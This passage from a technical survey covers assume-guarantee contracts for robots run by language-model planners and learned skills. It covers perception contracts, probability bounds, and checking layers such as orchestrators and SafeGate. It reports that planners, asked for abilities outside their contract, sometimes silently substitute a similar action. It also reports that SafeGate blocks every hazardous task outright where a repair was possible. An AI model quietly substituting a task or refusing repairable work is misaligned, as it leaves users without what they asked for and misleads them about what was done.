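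Isolated bad reports probably do little harm, because the next good report corrects the course. But a conformance figure is the same whether 14 errors are spread over the approach or occur in a row just before touchdown. Li and colleagues also point out that the figure applies only while reports come from the same distribution as the samples.

### From a report back to the possible states

The map M takes the true state as input, but a robot in operation has only the report y. The preimage of y, written M⁻¹(y), is the set of all states x for which y lies in M(x). If perception conforms to the contract, this set contains the true state.

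In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a neural network to produce such a set directly. Given a report and the robot's own state, the network outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the true value. Training penalises both misses and volume, because an ellipsoid as large as the room would never miss but be useless. They tested the network on a real quadcopter that had to shut off its motors within a box 10 cm wide around a landing pad. The ellipsoid missed the true position in fewer than 0.2 percent of test samples. A controller that used the ellipsoid landed safely, while a baseline controller without it failed. The experiment didn't test the mistakes of a learned detector, because conventional software located a printed marker on the pad and most of the error came from unsynchronised sensors.

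Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, apply the preimage to a car that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. At each moment, their software finds the states consistent with the perception report, keeps those from which the car could still stay safe with perfect perception, and picks the riskiest. The controller then acts as if the car were in that state. If a table edge were reported at 4 cm but could be anywhere from 3 to 5 cm away, a "carry" skill built this way would act as if it were 3 cm away.

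Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe if perception conforms fully and any control action that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps a less risky one safe. The second condition is plausible for braking, since braking hard enough for a 10-metre gap is also enough for a 15-metre one. It is doubtful when there is danger on both sides. Steering that rescues a car at the left edge of its lane would push a car near the right edge off the road. Similarly, a bowl standing between the table's edge and a glass has no single riskiest position to plan for.

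They tested the method in a driving simulator with three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With two neural networks that detected vehicles and lanes, it was safe only in the 9 scenarios with clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. On average, those 33 took 2.8 percent longer than with perfect perception.

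In the 12 scenarios that stayed unsafe, the true state had fallen outside the computed set, according to the logs. The researchers had trained a Bayesian neural network to compute this set instead of inverting a verified contract. The network's weights are random, so repeated queries give a spread of possible states. On test data, this spread contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time.

The failures also depended on the controller. On the same roads and in the same weather, nine occurred with one steering method, three with another and none with the third. This is probably because each controller takes the car through different states, some of which the network handles poorly. If so, a conformance figure measured with one controller may not hold for another. Similarly, a perception module tested with a slow arm may do worse when a new skill moves the arm differently.

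### What a probability of 0.98 can mean

Since no learned component conforms every time, its contract needs a probability. Suppose the contract for "switch hob" assumes that the knob is within reach and guarantees that the ring is on within five seconds. The claim that this contract holds with probability 0.98 could mean any of the following:

- The contract holds in 98 percent of all runs, including those in which the assumption fails.
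- Of the runs in which the assumption holds, 98 percent meet the guarantee.
- From every start the assumption permits, the skill succeeds with a probability of at least 0.98.

A poor skill can score well under the first reading. Suppose the knob is out of reach in 90 of 100 runs, and the skill fails in 2 of the other 10. The contract holds in 98 runs, because it counts as met whenever its assumption fails. The second reading gives 80 percent, the skill's success rate when the knob is within reach. The third reading is the strictest, and Klukas and Neary use it when they train teams against contracts.

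### Ten skills in a row

Suppose a longer kitchen job needs ten skills, and each succeeds with probability at least 0.98 from every permitted start, whatever happened before. Suppose also that each skill's effect satisfies the next one's precondition. Then whenever one skill succeeds, the next begins from a permitted start and has at least a 0.98 probability of success. The whole chain therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. The skills' failures need not be independent, because each skill's bound holds from whichever permitted start the previous skill produces.

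If 0.98 is only an average over starting states, the calculation is invalid. Suppose engineers test "switch hob" with the pan's handle at random angles, and it fails only when the handle covers the knob, which happens in 2 percent of trials. If "place pan" always leaves the handle over the knob, "switch hob" will always fail, and so will the chain. Testing each skill separately could give excellent results without revealing the problem.

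An average is safe to use if it comes from runs of the whole chain. If each of the ten contracts fails in at most 2 percent of those runs, then at most 20 percent of the runs contain any failure, so at least 80 percent succeed. This bound is slightly weaker than 0.82. Updating "place pan" changes the states from which every later skill starts, so their averages have to be measured again.

### How many trials a small failure rate takes

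Engineers usually estimate such probabilities from trials. If a skill's true failure rate is q, the chance of N successes in N independent trials is (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this equal to a small number β and solving for q gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, at confidence 1 − β:

> q ≤ 1 − β^(1/N)

With β = 0.05, 30 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is at most 9.5 percent. This bound applies to the 30 simulated landings and to the 30 ordinary episodes in the warehouse experiment by Damera and colleagues. For the drone's 20 flights, the bound is 13.9 percent. One failure in 30 trials raises the bound to about 15 percent.

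For a chain of ten skills to succeed 99 percent of the time, each skill can fail at most about once in a thousand attempts. Bounding a skill's failure rate at 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At one trial a minute, that is 50 hours for each skill, and the trials must be repeated whenever the skill is retrained.

Testing the skills separately also uses trials inefficiently. Suppose a team can run 300 skill executions. If it tests each of the ten skills 30 times without a failure and wants 95 percent confidence in all ten bounds together, it needs 99.5 percent confidence in each. Each skill's success rate is then at least 0.838, and the chain's is at least 0.17. If the team instead uses the 300 executions for 30 complete runs without a failure, the chain's success rate is at least 0.905, again with 95 percent confidence. Complete runs also start each skill from the states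 that occur in the job, but their result covers only that job and those exact versions of the skills.

Both tests measure averages over the starts in the trials. Trials alone cannot establish that a skill succeeds with probability 0.98 from *every* permitted start, because the assumption usually permits far more starts than anyone can try. An engineer would have to deliberately search for bad starts, narrow the assumption, or have reason to believe that similar starts give similar results.

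### Combining proofs, tests and suppliers' promises

Part of the cost of testing disappears if engineers can prove some cases and test only the rest. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, describe a tool for this. A user describes the distribution of scenes in Scenic, a programming language for generating simulator scenarios, and writes contracts for the components in temporal logic. The tool then accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract:

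| Evidence | Resulting probability |
|---|---|
| A proof that the Lean proof checker accepts | 1 |
| Simulated runs | A lower bound with a stated confidence, which for runs without a failure follows from the formula above |
| An assumption, such as a supplier's specification | Whatever probability and confidence the user enters |

The tool uses Pacti to combine contracts and adds rules for the probabilities. If one contract refines another, the stronger one's probability also applies to the weaker one. If two contracts hold with probabilities p₁ and p₂, their composition holds with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, so contracts at 0.99 and 0.97 give at least 0.96. This bound requires both probabilities to refer to the same distribution of runs, as with the averages over the whole chain. If the evidence for each result is independent, the confidences multiply, so two results at 99.9 percent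 confidence give one at 99.8 percent.

Vin and colleagues also introduce an operation called weak merge, which splits a contract into cases. In their example of emergency braking, a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with radar, laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy when the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy when there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. If the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is one of their readings or lies between them, so it is accurate whatever the camera's reading. The researchers proved this case, which covered 35 percent of the scenes, and used all their simulation time on the other 65 percent.

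| | Emergency braking | Drone in wind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes covered by proof and suppliers' promises | 35% | 53% |
| Lower bound after 8 hours, testing everything | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Lower bound after 8 hours, testing only the remaining scenes | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

For braking, 15 minutes of testing with the split gave a better bound than 8 hours without it. The gain depends on the tool being able to tell from the first moment of a scene which case applies, because it can then skip the simulation. In tests of a kitchen robot, the tool could skip scenes with the lamp on if the camera's maker vouched for them, but not scenes without steam, because steam may appear halfway through a run.

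Writing the Lean proofs for the braking example took the researchers a long time. For the drone, the coding assistant Claude Code wrote proofs of similar complexity in a few minutes. The tool generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks every step, so Lean would reject a faulty proof from a language model. This reduces the work of proving properties of the parts of a robot that are ordinary code, such as a speed cap.

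Although the tool is meant for systems with learned components, its case studies simulated sensor errors instead of using a neural network to interpret images. The camera reading in the braking example was the true distance plus a little random noise, and the drone's sensor readings were also true values with added errors. Vin and colleagues assumed that the suppliers' promises held and that full braking slows the car as expected with a probability of 99 percent. The final figures also depend on the chosen distribution of scenes, and the proven share would be smaller in a rainier region. The bounds apply to the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

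### An argument that agents need three layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, make a more general claim about agents controlled by language models. They argue that no single safety check can be enough, however good it is, because the information it needs arrives at different times. Their position paper reports no experiments. Applied to the kitchen, its premises are:

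- Whether the robot is authorised to carry out a plan must be settled before it acts, using only the instruction, the user's role and the rules. Physical actions such as spilling soup often cannot be undone.
- Whether the kitchen is one the robot is certified to work in depends on the actual kitchen. The robot can't know this until it has looked.
- Whether the arm moves safely depends on its motion, which doesn't exist until the arm is moving.

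They also assume that kitchens are sometimes unsuitable, and that motion sometimes goes wrong even in suitable ones. From this they conclude that a safe agent needs at least three separately certified layers. A user layer checks the plan, an operational layer checks the surroundings, and a functional layer supervises the motion, with each layer's guarantee serving as the next layer's assumption.

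The argument for three layers, which separately check the plan, the surroundings and the motion, is that merging any two causes a problem. A combined check of plan and surroundings either assesses the kitchen without observations of it or approves the plan too late. If one check covers surroundings and motion, its result for the surroundings can change at every control step, so the motion controller has no stable assumption to rely on. A combined check of plan and motion must still check each at a different time, so the two layers remain separate inside one component.

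The argument depends heavily on its first premise, which is stricter than its justification supports. Irreversible actions are a reason to authorise a plan before the robot *moves*, but a robot can look around the kitchen first without changing anything. A single check could then consider the instruction, the rules and the camera image together. That may even be better, because whether the robot should carry hot soup can depend on whether a child is in the room. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a check would still work in stages internally, and so would contain the layers in hidden form. But by that standard, almost any successful design has three layers. The claim is then that the stages should be visible so that others can audit them, which is a reasonable recommendation but weaker than the claim that three layers are necessary.

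The case against merging surroundings and motion is also questionable. A child can walk in while the robot is carrying the bowl, so a verdict from before the arm moves may soon be out of date. The proposed operational layer itself keeps checking during execution. A contract can handle such changes without a fixed verdict because its assumption can cover the whole run, as in "the ring stays clear".

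Bensalem and colleagues also acknowledge that three checks in sequence may be too slow for fast control, and that a layer blocking every action would count as perfectly safe. They cite a 2024 benchmark in which none of sixteen agents scored above 60 percent for safety, but describe this as consistent with their argument, not proof of it.

The probability that all three layers meet their guarantees is at least the sum of their individual probabilities minus 2. For illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, this lower bound is 0.77. The exact probability is the product of the first layer's probability of success, the second's given that the first succeeded, and the third's given that both did. If these are assumed to be 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the product is about 0.857.

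Another of their formulas takes the simple lower bound and adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together. They present the result as a lower bound too, but it is an upper bound because it counts as safe the runs in which all three layers fail. A safety case that used it would therefore overstate the robot's safety. In their example it gives 0.830, more than the 0.826 they calculate as exact. The product formula should also be exact, but it gives 0.857, so the example's inputs cannot all describe the same system.

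The product formula is sound, but it is the same calculation as for the chain of skills, works for any number of stages, and needs the same kind of evidence. The operational layer's figure has to come from plans the user layer approved, and the functional layer's from runs both earlier layers approved. Bensalem and colleagues say that no existing statistical method fully handles this for language models, because each step depends on earlier ones and several layers may share one model and fail together. If the supplier updates the model, the contracts can stay the same, but all the probabilities have to be remeasured.

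## Contracts between a language planner and the skills it calls

In the kitchen run, the hob stayed on because the planner never called "switch hob" a second time. A contract for the planner therefore has to cover the calls the planner must make as well as those it must avoid. Researchers have proposed several kinds of contract between a language model and a robot's skills, but most cover only the calls to avoid.

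### The planner's contract for the soup task

The planner controls which skill it calls next and when it declares the task finished, so its guarantee can cover only these two things. For the soup task, the contract could be:

- Assumption: the object list matches the kitchen whenever the planner reads it, and a skill reports success only if its effect holds.
- Guarantee: the planner calls a skill only when that skill's precondition holds, and it leaves no duty unfinished.

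A duty here is something that one call makes necessary and a later call has to settle. Switching the hob on creates a duty to switch it off, and opening the fridge creates a duty to close it. The system's contract requires the hob to be off within 60 seconds of the soup reaching the bowl. If "switch hob" takes up to five seconds, the planner's share is:

> always (soup in bowl → within 55 seconds, hob off or planner calls "switch hob, off")
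>
> always (planner declares the task finished → hob off)

The original run breaks both formulas.

The planner has to look ahead to call skills only when their preconditions hold. After pouring, the gripper still holds the pan, so the planner has to call "place pan" early enough to free the gripper for the knob. Sometimes it also has to choose how an earlier skill runs. Text2Motion, the planner described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, handles a task in which the robot picks up a hook, pulls a block closer with it and then picks up the block. Many grasps would satisfy "hook in gripper", but the planner computes one that also lets the hook reach the block. Text2Motion succeeded on 82 percent of a set of tabletop tasks, compared with 13 percent for earlier language-based planners.

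The planner and the skills depend on each other. Each skill's contract assumes that the planner calls it only when its preconditions hold, and the planner checks those preconditions partly from what earlier skills reported. The step-by-step argument that resolved the circular dependence between perception and grasping also works here, because each call depends only on earlier reports. But the argument covers only promises that fail at a definite moment, which is a good reason to give every duty a deadline.

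### When a report is not enough

The assumption that skills report truthfully is doubtful when the skills are learned, because their reports can be predictions, as in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*. If "switch hob" brushes past the knob and reports success, the planner declares the task finished with the hob still on. The planner has not broken its contract, because its guarantee applies only when the reports are true.

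Some designs therefore require separate evidence. *RegenHarness* (2026), a framework for robot agents, distinguishes a task's success conditions from the final status that a controller returns. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with a contract for each device that lists the conditions for using it, the intended effects, the observations that count as evidence of those effects, and the rules for recovery. An acknowledgement from the device does not count as evidence. The software also records unresolved obligations and rejects any claim of completion while one is open. The language model cannot erase these obligations by changing its plan. The planner no longer has to assume that skills' reports are true, but it depends more on perception.

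After the software rejects a claim that a task is complete, the robot still has to finish the task. In three simulated household episodes, an agent had to put an object into a container and close it, and the researchers withheld the evidence that the object was inside. The software blocked every attempt to repeat the placement, but it also did not let the agent close the container, and the agent gave up in all three episodes. A kitchen robot with similar rules might leave the hob on because it couldn't confirm that the soup was in the bowl. Its designer would have to allow the command "switch hob, off" regardless of how the pouring went.

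### Telling the planner the rules or enforcing them

A developer can write the contract into the planner's prompt, or have ordinary code check every call. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, varied the two independently. They used a simulated drone that searches for a target and a ground vehicle that drives to it, and a real humanoid and a four-legged robot that transport objects together. The checking code, called the orchestrator, verifies five things before each call:

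- The robot has the skill.
- The arguments are valid.
- The call is the next permitted step.
- The preconditions hold in the robot's current state.
- Any value that the mission itself has to produce, such as the location the drone finds, is available.

When the planner only had the rules in its prompt, more than 20 percent of the calls that went through were invalid. With the orchestrator, none were, and it blocked every fault the researchers injected. The absence of invalid calls is unsurprising if the orchestrator's own rules determined what counted as invalid. A more informative result is that planners with more information sometimes stopped inventing skills and instead proposed plausible but wrong actions, which are harder to detect. The orchestrator therefore also does not substitute an available object or place for the one the user named.

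Code like this can enforce the first half of the planner's guarantee by blocking bad calls, but it cannot add a call that the planner left out. The orchestrator would have accepted the original soup plan unless someone had made "switch hob, off" a required step.

### What the proposals mean by "contract"

The word "contract" has very different meanings in this literature. *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026) uses it for the list of skills and operators that a language model may use to build a robot program. *DynaHarness* (2026) uses it for a set of rules that every command must satisfy, whether a hand-written skill or a learned policy carries it out. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which turns a task's hazards into conditions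 on the robot's actions. CROME, the framework that Mallozzi and colleagues built for their patrol robot, uses assume-guarantee contracts in the strict sense.

| Proposal | Contents | Author | Checker | Time of check | What it states about the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salfity and colleagues | Skills with parameter types, permitted operators, optional templates | Robot's developer | Robot's software | Before the program runs | Nothing |
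| Liu and colleagues | Roles, skills, order of steps, valid arguments | Developers | Orchestrator | Before the mission and before each call | Conditions at the time of a call |
| *DynaHarness* | Resolved parameters, step budget, expiry, recorded ending | System's designers | Scheduler in ordinary code | Before and during each command | Conditions at the start of a command |
| Li and colleagues (ADF-EA) | Conditions of use, effects, evidence, recovery rules | People who know the device | Run-time software | Before and after each call, and at completion | Conditions at the time of a call |
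| Obi and colleagues (SafeGate) | Invariants, guards, abort conditions | Software, from templates that people wrote | Plan verifier, then monitor | Before the plan runs, then around each action | Conditions on the scene and on people nearby |
| Mallozzi and colleagues (CROME) | Assumption and guarantee in temporal logic, with a context | Mission designer | Solvers | At design time | Assumptions about whole runs |

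Only CROME states assumptions about the environment in the full sense. The behaviour-tree contract is an interface schema that defines a valid call, much like the "typed planning contract" in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*. The other four lie in between, because they test facts about the world but don't separate assumptions about the environment from the robot's guarantees. If a child steps up to a robot carrying soup, an assume-guarantee contract can classify this as a broken assumption. SafeGate would treat a forbidden distance as a violation and halt, whoever caused it. That is reasonable for stopping an arm, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which component to change.

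Other uses are even looser. In *VASO* (2026), a skill's "semantic contract" consists of a plan template in text and a function that labels each moment with the predicates that hold. *Soteria* (2026) defines preconditions and postconditions for an agent's software tools, and its safety rules apply to whole sequences of tool calls.

### Programs built from a list of skills

A behaviour tree is a program that arranges skills in branches, for instance to search the pantry for bread and then try the fridge if there is none. In Salfity and colleagues' system, a coding agent fetches the contract from the robot, then writes a tree and submits it. The robot's software checks that the tree has the right format, contains only permitted operators, and calls only listed skills with parameters of the right type. If the tree fails a check, the agent gets the error messages and tries again.

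The researchers tested two language models on 110 simulated tasks, 50 of which varied the wording of the instructions. They ran each model with and without templates for common patterns such as searching several places.

| Model | Templates | Valid tree at first attempt | Task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | no | 98% | 92% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma4:31b | no | 88% | 50% |
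| Gemma4:31b | yes | 90% | 83% |

The third row shows that a valid tree can still fail when executed. Of the smaller model's 55 failures without templates, 37 were errors during execution. A typical error was trying to grasp an object while already holding another. Such a call passes this validation because it has the right form, even though it breaks a precondition. The planner's contract for the soup task would forbid it.

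The researchers also gave the agent ten requests that needed abilities outside the contract, such as speaking or following someone. The models refused only 50 to 70 percent of them. In most other cases, the agent wrote a valid tree for something similar. When asked to call the elevator, it sent the robot to the elevator and had it wait. Similarly, a kitchen robot without a "switch hob" skill might put the soup on a cold ring, wait four minutes and serve it.

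In 14 tasks on a real mobile robot, both models always produced a valid tree within the permitted retries, and human observers judged most tasks successful. Sonnet needed 50 to 70 seconds to fetch the contract and write a tree, and Gemma needed 130 to 140. In the kitchen, a planner that started only after the soup was in the bowl could therefore miss the 55-second deadline before calling any skill. In preliminary tests, an agent that already had the robot's information took 5 to 10 seconds.

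### One contract for hand-written and learned skills

DynaHarness divides the planner's work between a small vision-language model and a program in ordinary code. The model proposes a skill and names the objects involved, but gives no positions. The program, which makes a decision twice a second, works out the physical parameters and adds a budget of control steps and a lease, meaning a permission that expires. The contract then requires every command to be:

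- grounded, so that the software can resolve its parameters and confirm its preconditions before it starts
- bounded by the budget, the lease and a safety check that runs 50 times a second
- verifiable, in that it ends on a recorded condition
- attributable, through a log of each decision and the reason for it

The same rules apply to hand-written skills, which compute motions from geometry, and to π0.5, an unmodified vision-language-action model. In one episode the model proposed pushing a plate to the front of a stove. The software rejected the push because the gripper's jaw was too narrow for it, and had the arm pick up the plate and place it there instead. A skill also won't start if it can't finish within its step budget. In one group of tasks, an episode lasted 300 steps, a pick-and-place took about 230, and turning a knob typically took 211, so the robot couldn't do both in one episode.

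On LIBERO-Pro, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks with altered instructions or moved objects, DynaHarness succeeded from 75.2 percent of 800 new starting states, compared with 17.5 percent for the learned policy alone. The contract by itself explains little of this gain. An early version, before the researchers added skills and revised the execution code, scored 13.9 percent, compared with 17.1 percent for the policy alone. Removing seven hand-written contact skills from the later version cut its success from 74.0 to 16.6 percent. Keeping the skills but switching off substitution and other responses to failure reduced success to 63.9 percent, so managing the commands during execution added about ten percentage points. In 570 of 770 recorded episodes, the robot never used the learned policy.

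One task was to turn off a stove. In one run the success condition held for only about half a second, so a check once a second could miss it. Across 20 replays, checking once a second gave a success rate of 25 percent. The rate rose to 95 percent when the software retained any success it detected and read the result on a different schedule. A retained success shows that the stove was off at some moment ("eventually hob off"), but a household also needs it to stay off.

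In these simulations, the simulator supplied the geometry and determined success, so a misread camera image could not cause a false report. On a real arm that relied on camera images, success rates ranged from 70 to 90 percent across four tasks, with ten trials per task.

### Contracts that depend on context

CROME attaches a context to each contract, such as "day" or "night". The patrol robot visits two regions in turn by day and two others by night. It greets people at any hour but registers them only by day. The software groups the contracts that apply in each context, composes them, and builds a separate controller for each group. It then adds controllers that move the robot from one group's regions to the other's when the context changes.

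The greeting contract explicitly assumes that people keep turning up. The framework also explicitly assumes that exactly one context is active at a time, that each context keeps returning, and that each lasts longer than the robot needs to switch over. Without a minimum duration, day and night could alternate at every step, and the robot would spend the whole mission travelling between regions.

Solving the mission as a single formula took 35.6 seconds and produced a controller with 119 states. CROME split the mission and took 1.6 seconds in total, and its two task controllers had five and three states. Both approaches construct finite machines from exact rules, so the comparison is not evidence about learned skills.

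For the kitchen, a designer might use the contexts "child in the room" and "no child in the room". CROME evaluates each contract only over the periods when its context is active, joined together as if they were continuous. Suppose the rule that the hob must be off within 60 seconds of pouring belongs only to the context without a child. If a child comes in ten seconds after the pouring, the countdown stops even though the child is now at risk. If both contexts contain the rule, the child's arrival gives the robot up to another 60 seconds. A designer who wants one uninterrupted deadline has to state it outside the contexts.

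### SafeGate, from hazards to conditions

CROME relies on a designer to think of the requirements. SafeGate has a language model look for hazards in each new command, using ideas from ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots. Its pipeline has six stages:

1. A language model examines the command, the scene, the user and the robot's abilities. It looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, where "consequential" means that the result is dangerous even if the action was not. It has to flag missing information instead of assuming that all is well.
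2. The software matches each hazard to a template in a library that people wrote, and fills in the objects from the command. Each template contains conditions that prevent the hazard.
3. Fixed rules decide what happens next. SafeGate rejects a command with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. It asks the user if critical information is missing, and it also holds back if a hazard has no template, until someone writes one. It authorises everything else.
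4. For an authorised command, the software combines the templates' conditions into a contract of invariants, which must hold in every state, guards, which must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions, which must never become true.
5. A planner writes a plan under these conditions. A verifier steps through the plan symbolically, tracking such things as object positions and which appliances are on, and checks every condition. If repeated repairs fail, SafeGate rejects the command.
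6. During execution, a monitor checks the conditions before and after each action and halts the robot permanently on a violation.

In the kitchen example, the first stage could well find the hot ring. The remedy is harder to express because none of the three kinds of condition has a deadline. "Hob off" can't be an invariant because the hob must be on to warm the soup. A guard could require the hob to be off before "carry" starts, which would have corrected the original plan. That guard would not help if the planner stopped after pouring, because a guard takes effect only when the planner calls the action it protects.

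### How well SafeGate recognised hazards

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 written commands, which experts had labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier safety frameworks for robots that use language models, and with two language models that judged the commands directly. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all ran on GPT-4o.

| Method | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands on which it asked or held back |
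|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | not possible |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | not possible |

SafeGate was the only method that accepted more than 90 percent of the safe commands and none of the unsafe ones. Because the test had only 100 unsafe commands, SafeGate's true acceptance rate for unsafe commands could still be as high as 3 percent at 95 percent confidence, and this bound applies only to commands like those in the test. SafeGate's lead over SELP on safe commands was not statistically significant. The comparison also favors SafeGate because SELP assumes that the command is safe and focuses on making the plan obey its constraints.

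The last column is less favourable to SafeGate. The right response to an ambiguous command was to ask, but SafeGate decided without asking in more than 70 percent of these cases, compared with fewer than 10 percent for GPT-4o alone. The zero in the table covers only commands that the experts had labelled unsafe, so it leaves out any ambiguous command that SafeGate wrongly authorised.

The researchers wrote the first set of templates and also assembled the benchmark, so the templates may fit the benchmark's hazards better than those of an unfamiliar household. SafeGate should hold back when a hazard has no template, but it can do so only if the language model detects the hazard.

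A second test used 30 scenarios in AI2-THOR, a household simulator. Ten combined harmless elements into a hazard, ten left out important information, and ten involved an action that was safe to perform but left a danger for someone later. SafeGate blocked all 30. RoboGuard authorised 28, including all ten that left a danger behind. SELP rejected most of those ten but authorised every scenario with missing information, because it derives its constraints only from the wording of the command.

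All 30 scenarios were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have had the same score. The ten that left a danger behind resemble the hob case, and SafeGate succeeded on them by not doing the task. A household that asks for soup wants the robot to warm it *and* turn off the ring. The SafeGate paper lists repairing such commands instead of rejecting them as future work.

SafeGate blocked every simulated task, so its contracts were never used during a run in the simulator. The researchers tried the later stages on a real robot and describe the invariants as a useful shield during execution, but they report only qualitative results, with no count of violations caught or missed. The figures therefore support SafeGate as a filter for commands, but they don't show how well its contracts work while a robot moves.

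### Robots without an internal interface

All these designs require a planner that calls separate skills, which some robots lack. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes how a vision-language-action model can combine perception, language understanding and motion in a single network. If such a model warmed the soup by itself, there would be no object list to keep current and no calls to check. Another survey, *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), adds that these models usually lack transparency and behave unpredictably. On this view, robotics may be moving away from the architecture that contracts between planner and skills suit.

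The network still has an outer boundary, which is all an assume-guarantee contract needs, because the contract is defined only in terms of runs. Assigning responsibility even becomes simpler, since the network alone must meet the guarantees that the planner, the skills and perception would otherwise have shared. Several systems already place checks at this boundary. *Pre-VLA* (2026) evaluates each short sequence of proposed actions before the robot carries it out. *VLSA* (2025) argues that penalties during training make safety only a soft goal, so it adds a layer that enforces explicit constraints while the model runs. DynaHarness treats π0.5 as one skill among many and can stop it when its budget runs out.

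The reply is sound, but a contract at the outer boundary is harder to support with evidence. Engineers can't test "pour" against its own clause and reuse the result in another task, so they need complete runs of every task and must repeat them after retraining. A failed run is also less useful for finding what to fix. A check on the motions may also need its own perception. Capping the arm's speed requires only the motor commands, but keeping the pan's handle inside the edge requires knowing where the handle is.

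Like the orchestrator, a filter that can only block motions can't make the network reach for the knob. To make the hob safe, the household would need another component that can act by itself, such as a timer that cuts the power to the ring.

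## Stating what a skill must leave unchanged

A timer that cuts the power to the ring guards against one foreseen danger, but a moving arm can disturb much else in a kitchen. The contracts for "place pan" and the other skills mostly state what each skill should achieve. They also need frame conditions, which state what the skill must leave unchanged. Frame conditions are harder to write than effects because a skill has only a handful of effects but thousands of things it should not do.

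### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, when they tried to write down in logic how actions change the world. A 1986 summary, *The Frame Problem Today*, defines it as the problem of how to avoid stating everything an action doesn't change.

Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, explain it with a robot that drops things. A fragile object breaks when the robot drops it. Suppose the robot drops a plate while a red cup stands on the shelf. Everyone knows that the cup is still red, but this doesn't follow from the rule about breaking, which has nothing in it about colours. A reasoning program needs another rule, called a frame axiom:

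> if y has colour c and the robot drops x, then y still has colour c

Concluding that the cup is still whole requires a second frame axiom, the cup's position requires a third, and every other action requires its own set. With M actions and N properties, the total is almost M × N axioms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. A kitchen robot with 20 skills and 300 predicates would need close to 6,000.

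Many of these axioms also have exceptions. Moving an object doesn't change its colour unless the object lands in paint, and "place pan" doesn't move the bowl unless the bowl is in the way. Even a complete list of axioms would cover only the properties that somebody had thought of.

### What planners assume

Planners avoid the list by treating everything that an action's effects don't mention as unchanged. Raymond Reiter turned this convention into a formula, which Bacchus and colleagues adopt. For the predicate "front ring on" and any action a, it reads:

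> front ring on after a ⇔ a switches the front ring on, or the front ring was on before and a does not switch it off

The robot now needs one statement per predicate, which makes 300 instead of nearly 6,000. From these statements, the planner can infer that the bowl of soup stays where it is while "place pan" puts the pan back, so "carry" can follow.

The formula assumes that the written effects cover every way an action can change the predicate, which Bacchus and colleagues call a completeness assumption. When "place pan" brushes the rear ring's knob and turns the ring on, this assumption is false, but the skill has broken no contract, because none required it to leave the knob alone. The convention is a modelling assumption about how the planner reasons, and the people who trained the skill may never have heard of it.

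The assumption that a skill changes only what its listed effects mention can also fail when every skill works perfectly. If a spoon is standing in the bowl, "carry" moves the spoon too, but a planner given only the listed effect, "bowl on table", will send the robot to look for the spoon on the worktop. Bacchus and colleagues exclude such indirect effects from their solution, although an extension they cite can handle some of them.

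The number of facts a skill changes also depends on the choice of predicates. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so switching the fridge off changes a fact about every particle in the universe. The predicate "within reach of the arm" creates a milder version of this problem for a robot designer, because it can change for dozens of objects when the robot rolls forward a metre.

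### A list of permitted changes

A contract can turn the planner's assumption into a promise. In program verification, a routine's specification may list the variables it is allowed to change, and everything else must stay the same. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications*, brought the frame problem into this field. Meyer (2015), in *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, still counted it among the most vexing open problems of verification. If W is the list of predicates a skill may change, the clause is:

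> for every predicate p outside W, at every step of the skill: p has the value it had at the start

For "place pan", W would contain the positions of the pan and the arm, the gripper's state, and "ring is clear". If the arm turns the rear knob, the skill has broken its contract, even if the arm turns the knob back before the skill finishes.

Meyer proposes deriving the list of properties a routine may change from its postcondition, instead of writing the list by hand, and then computing which properties the routine actually changes. Engineers could derive the list for a skill with written effects, but they can't compute the actual changes for a trained network, so they would have to observe many runs instead.

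A kitchen also changes in ways the arm doesn't cause. The soup cools, and a child may move the bowl while the arm is busy. As written, the clause counts both changes as violations by "place pan". It is better to forbid only changes that the arm causes, provided the robot can identify them.

The clause also does not restrict anything in W. The pan's position is in W, so the handle may end up anywhere. "Switch hob" needs to be allowed to change "ring on", so the clause is satisfied even if the ring stays on all night.

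### Two benchmarks that missed extra changes

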